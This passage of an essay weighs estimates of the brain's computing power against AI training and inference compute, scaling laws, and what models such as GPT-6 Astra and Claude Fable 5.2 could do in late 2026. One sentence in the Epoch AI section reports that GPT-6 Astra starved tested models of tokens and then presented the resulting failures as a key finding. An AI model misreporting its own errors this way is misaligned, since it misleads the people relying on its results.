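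Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while the computers AI researchers had been using fell short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. He didn't expect that finding the right structure would require a theory. Evolution had found it through small steps, each useful in itself, in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments" by his estimate, and he thought engineers could search the same way. But he doubted that ten researchers with supercomputers could do the large amount of trial and error this needed.

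Sutton's essay also contains an argument that today's systems fall short, although he wrote it before large language models became well known. He wanted AI systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to what he wanted, but a finished model usually stays fixed while people use it.

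### Trading hardware against software

AI Impacts calls software "human-level" if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any behaviour a person can produce. The trade-off between the two can then be written as

hardware × software efficiency ≥ B

where the brain's efficiency is 1. A program a hundred times less efficient than the brain needs a hundred times its computation, or 10^17 FLOP/s if B is 10^15. One that is ten times more efficient needs only 10^14.

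In 2017, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware at human cost already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. Since human-level AI had not arrived, the 30% chance was slight evidence against the idea that hardware matters much more than software. The same reasoning still applies, but the result is less clear now because hardware has since passed several estimates of the brain's computing power at a competitive hourly cost, and AI has also become far more capable.

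The formula is difficult to apply because efficiency varies enormously from task to task. Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, although he thought it would take 10^14 instructions per second to match the whole brain. Even the earliest computers were therefore far more efficient than a person at arithmetic. He guessed that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. If a program has no way of doing a task, its efficiency is zero and no amount of hardware will make up for it. A single threshold for human-level AI would exist only if one program had about the same efficiency at everything people do.

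### What more computation buys

Scaling laws are the best-measured link between computation and performance. They describe how a model's prediction error, called the loss, falls as developers use more computation to train it. In the simplest form,

L = A × C^(−α)

C is the training computation in FLOP, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. For a language model, the loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If it typically gives the right token a probability of one in eight, the loss is 3 bits, because 2^3 is 8.

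Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that α was about 0.05 for language models. At that value, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. In the table, the loss starts at a hypothetical 3 bits at 10^23 FLOP, and the cost of computation is based on October 2026 rental prices for H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Training computation, FLOP | Rent | Loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
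| 10^23 | $190,000 | 3.00 |
| 10^24 | $1.9 million | 2.67 |
| 10^25 | $19 million | 2.38 |
| 10^26 | $190 million | 2.12 |
| 10^27 | $1.9 billion | 1.89 |

The first tenfold increase in computation costs an extra $1.7 million and lowers the loss by 0.33 bits, while the last costs an extra $1.7 billion and lowers it by 0.23 bits. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation. More elaborate versions of the law add a constant that the loss can never fall below, because no model can predict text perfectly.

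A lower loss doesn't translate directly into ability. The loss is an average over all the text, most of which is ordinary words, while the answer to a physics problem may depend on a few tokens. Long tasks also magnify small differences in error rate. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a mistake in any one ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A smooth improvement in the error rate can therefore go unnoticed for years and then appear as a sudden new ability. A model that detects and corrects its own mistakes could succeed much more often.

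Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note cases where the simple form fails. They consider it impossible to say definitively how abilities will grow with effective compute, which they expect to increase about tenfold a year. Progress will be steady if each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute, but explosive if ability grows in proportion to compute. Scaling laws cannot be used to tell which will happen, because they predict a model's loss, and nobody has found the loss at which a model becomes as capable as a person.

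### The computation in a running model

The computation that a finished model uses is easier to compare with the brain's. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, it performs

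2 × 32 × 10^9 × 50 = 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is about 310 times less than Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, so hardware that matched his figure could run about 310 such streams at once if it reached full speed. The formula omits the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which can add a lot when the text is long. Even so, the model uses far less computation than most estimates for the brain.

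Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 takes much less computation to run than a human brain, but training it took more than a brain performs in a lifetime. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, for a total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is three times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in a lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s.

Companies do not publish the size of their best models, but prices give a rough upper limit on how much computing the models use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that is $7.20 an hour, enough to rent 2.6 H100s, which would perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. If Anthropic paid only the purchase price of average AI chips and ran them for three years, the same revenue would cover almost 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The true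 figure is probably well below this, because the price also covers other costs and chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A leading model could therefore run at close to brain scale or at a small fraction of it.

The HC1 chip offers a test of the idea that brain-scale computation makes a machine intelligent. It runs a language model with 8 billion parameters at around 10,000 tokens per second, which takes 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. By Moravec's estimate, that is more computation than a human brain performs. But the chip only produces a small model's answers very quickly. Using the extra speed to get better answers would require a method such as having the model try many solutions and check them.

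### Animals as a test

If computation sets the level of intelligence, animals with more of it should be more capable, and AI systems should fall into the same order. Some forecasters have tested this by extending the lifetime calculation to other species. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds. At up to 100 signals per synapse per second:

10^9 synapses × 100 per second × 10^6 seconds = 10^17 operations

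The table compares several animals with AI systems. The human figure is based on 10^16 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, which gives ten times the lifetime total using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Brain or AI system | What it does | Computation for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | | 10^17 |
| AlexNet (2012) | Recognises images | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo (2015) | Plays Go | 5 × 10^20 |
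| Cat | | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT (2022) | Plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Writes text | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | | 10^25 |
| Largest training runs, late 2026 | | 10^26 to a few times 10^27 |

The order of the animals is about what most people would expect. The AI systems also become more impressive further down the table, and none of them copies an animal's brain. Supporters of the comparison add that humans and other apes separated too recently for much new brain machinery to have evolved. In their view, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer, and language let each generation learn from all the previous ones.

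Animals and machines match less closely than the table suggests. No one can say whether playing Go is harder than what a cat does. VPT learned largely from recordings of human players, an advantage ravens don't have. The assumed rate of 100 signals per second is close to a maximum. If the average is nearer one, as energy use suggests for the human cortex, the computing estimate for every animal falls by a factor of about 100, while the estimates for the AI systems don't change.

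Whales also challenge the view that brain-scale computation is enough for human-level intelligence. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with 15 billion in a human's. Supporters of the view reply that the whale matures faster and has less to learn from in the open ocean, where tools are of little use. If so, the kind of experience matters as well as the amount of computation.

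Recent AI models are a harder test of the idea that intelligence depends only on computation. The largest training runs now use ten to a few hundred times as much computation as the human figure in the table, so if the idea were right, the resulting models should be better than people at nearly everything.

### What models could do in late 2026

AI models come close to human-level ability in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the released model of that name scored 98% on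 Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the benchmark. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%.

GPT-6 Astra and its rivals do much worse at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average, and any result below 100% would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

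The next round included newer models, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI ability.

The test is strict, however, and Epoch AI had already removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The October round also found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

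The Remote Labor Index measures paid work more directly. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index gives AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design, and human evaluators decide whether the result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of one of the hardest mathematics tests.

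Some of the rise came from better software around the models, which helps them use tools and keep track of long projects. But a sixteenfold increase in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that these projects require something the current approach can't provide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks the gain shows that the new model can do work that AI previously couldn't. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds that it falls well behind people in important areas, though no longer mainly because of simple errors.

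Moravec had predicted an uneven pattern of this kind. He compared rising computer power to a flood covering a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048. People are much better at the skills on the peaks because evolution refined those skills for much longer.

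AI became good at mathematics before physical work, as he expected, but it learned to converse fluently earlier than his map implies. Physical work may soon follow. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can control robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and that it can do some tasks it was not specifically trained for. On a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built for the purpose.

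### Explaining the mismatch

One explanation for AI's success on so little computation is that many tasks require less than 10^15 FLOP/s. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. A model the size of Kimi K2 would use 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP if it wrote ten million tokens while working on a problem. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform that much computation in less than 11 minutes. OpenAI has not said how large its unreleased model is or how long it worked, so its total could be far higher. But a mathematician may spend months or years on an open problem, and the model's total could be many times this estimate and still be less than the computation a brain performs in that time.

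Dettmers argues that the usual estimates of the brain's computation are much too low. He thinks Kurzweil's method, which counts neurons, connections and spikes, leaves out most of what neurons do, and he compares a single neuron to an entire convolutional network, the type that recognises images. He therefore thought a technological singularity unlikely this century. His inputs are shaky, since he gives the brain about 10 trillion synapses in total but the average neuron 5,000 or more, which implies at least 400 trillion. Even if he is right, a higher estimate for the brain would make it more surprising if far less computation were enough for research-level mathematics, unless mathematics doesn't need most of the brain's computation.

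The language model's 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s and the brain's 10^15 are hard to compare because they cover different work. The brain's total includes seeing, moving and running a body as well as thinking, while a language model can devote all its computation to text. The brain also keeps learning as it works, whereas a model does most of its learning beforehand. The brain figure can still help estimate costs, but a machine's speed alone is weak evidence of what it can do.

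Even among leading models, the ranking depends on the skill tested. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculates separate scores for each field from Epoch AI's benchmark data. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The split probably reflects what developers train their models to do more than differences in computation, since more computation should have helped with both skills.

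The remaining explanation is that the models lack abilities that every healthy brain has. The best candidate is learning from experience. A new employee who makes a cluttered chart can learn the house style within weeks, but Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which models play the same complex board game repeatedly. By July 2026, there was little evidence that they learned from their earlier games.

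That result predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and low scores can quickly become outdated, as they did on the Remote Labor Index. If larger training runs alone enable later models to improve from one game to the next, Moravec will have been right about this ability too. If models still can't do this after another tenfold increase in effective compute, that would be good evidence that AI still needs a conceptual breakthrough of the kind McCarthy expected.
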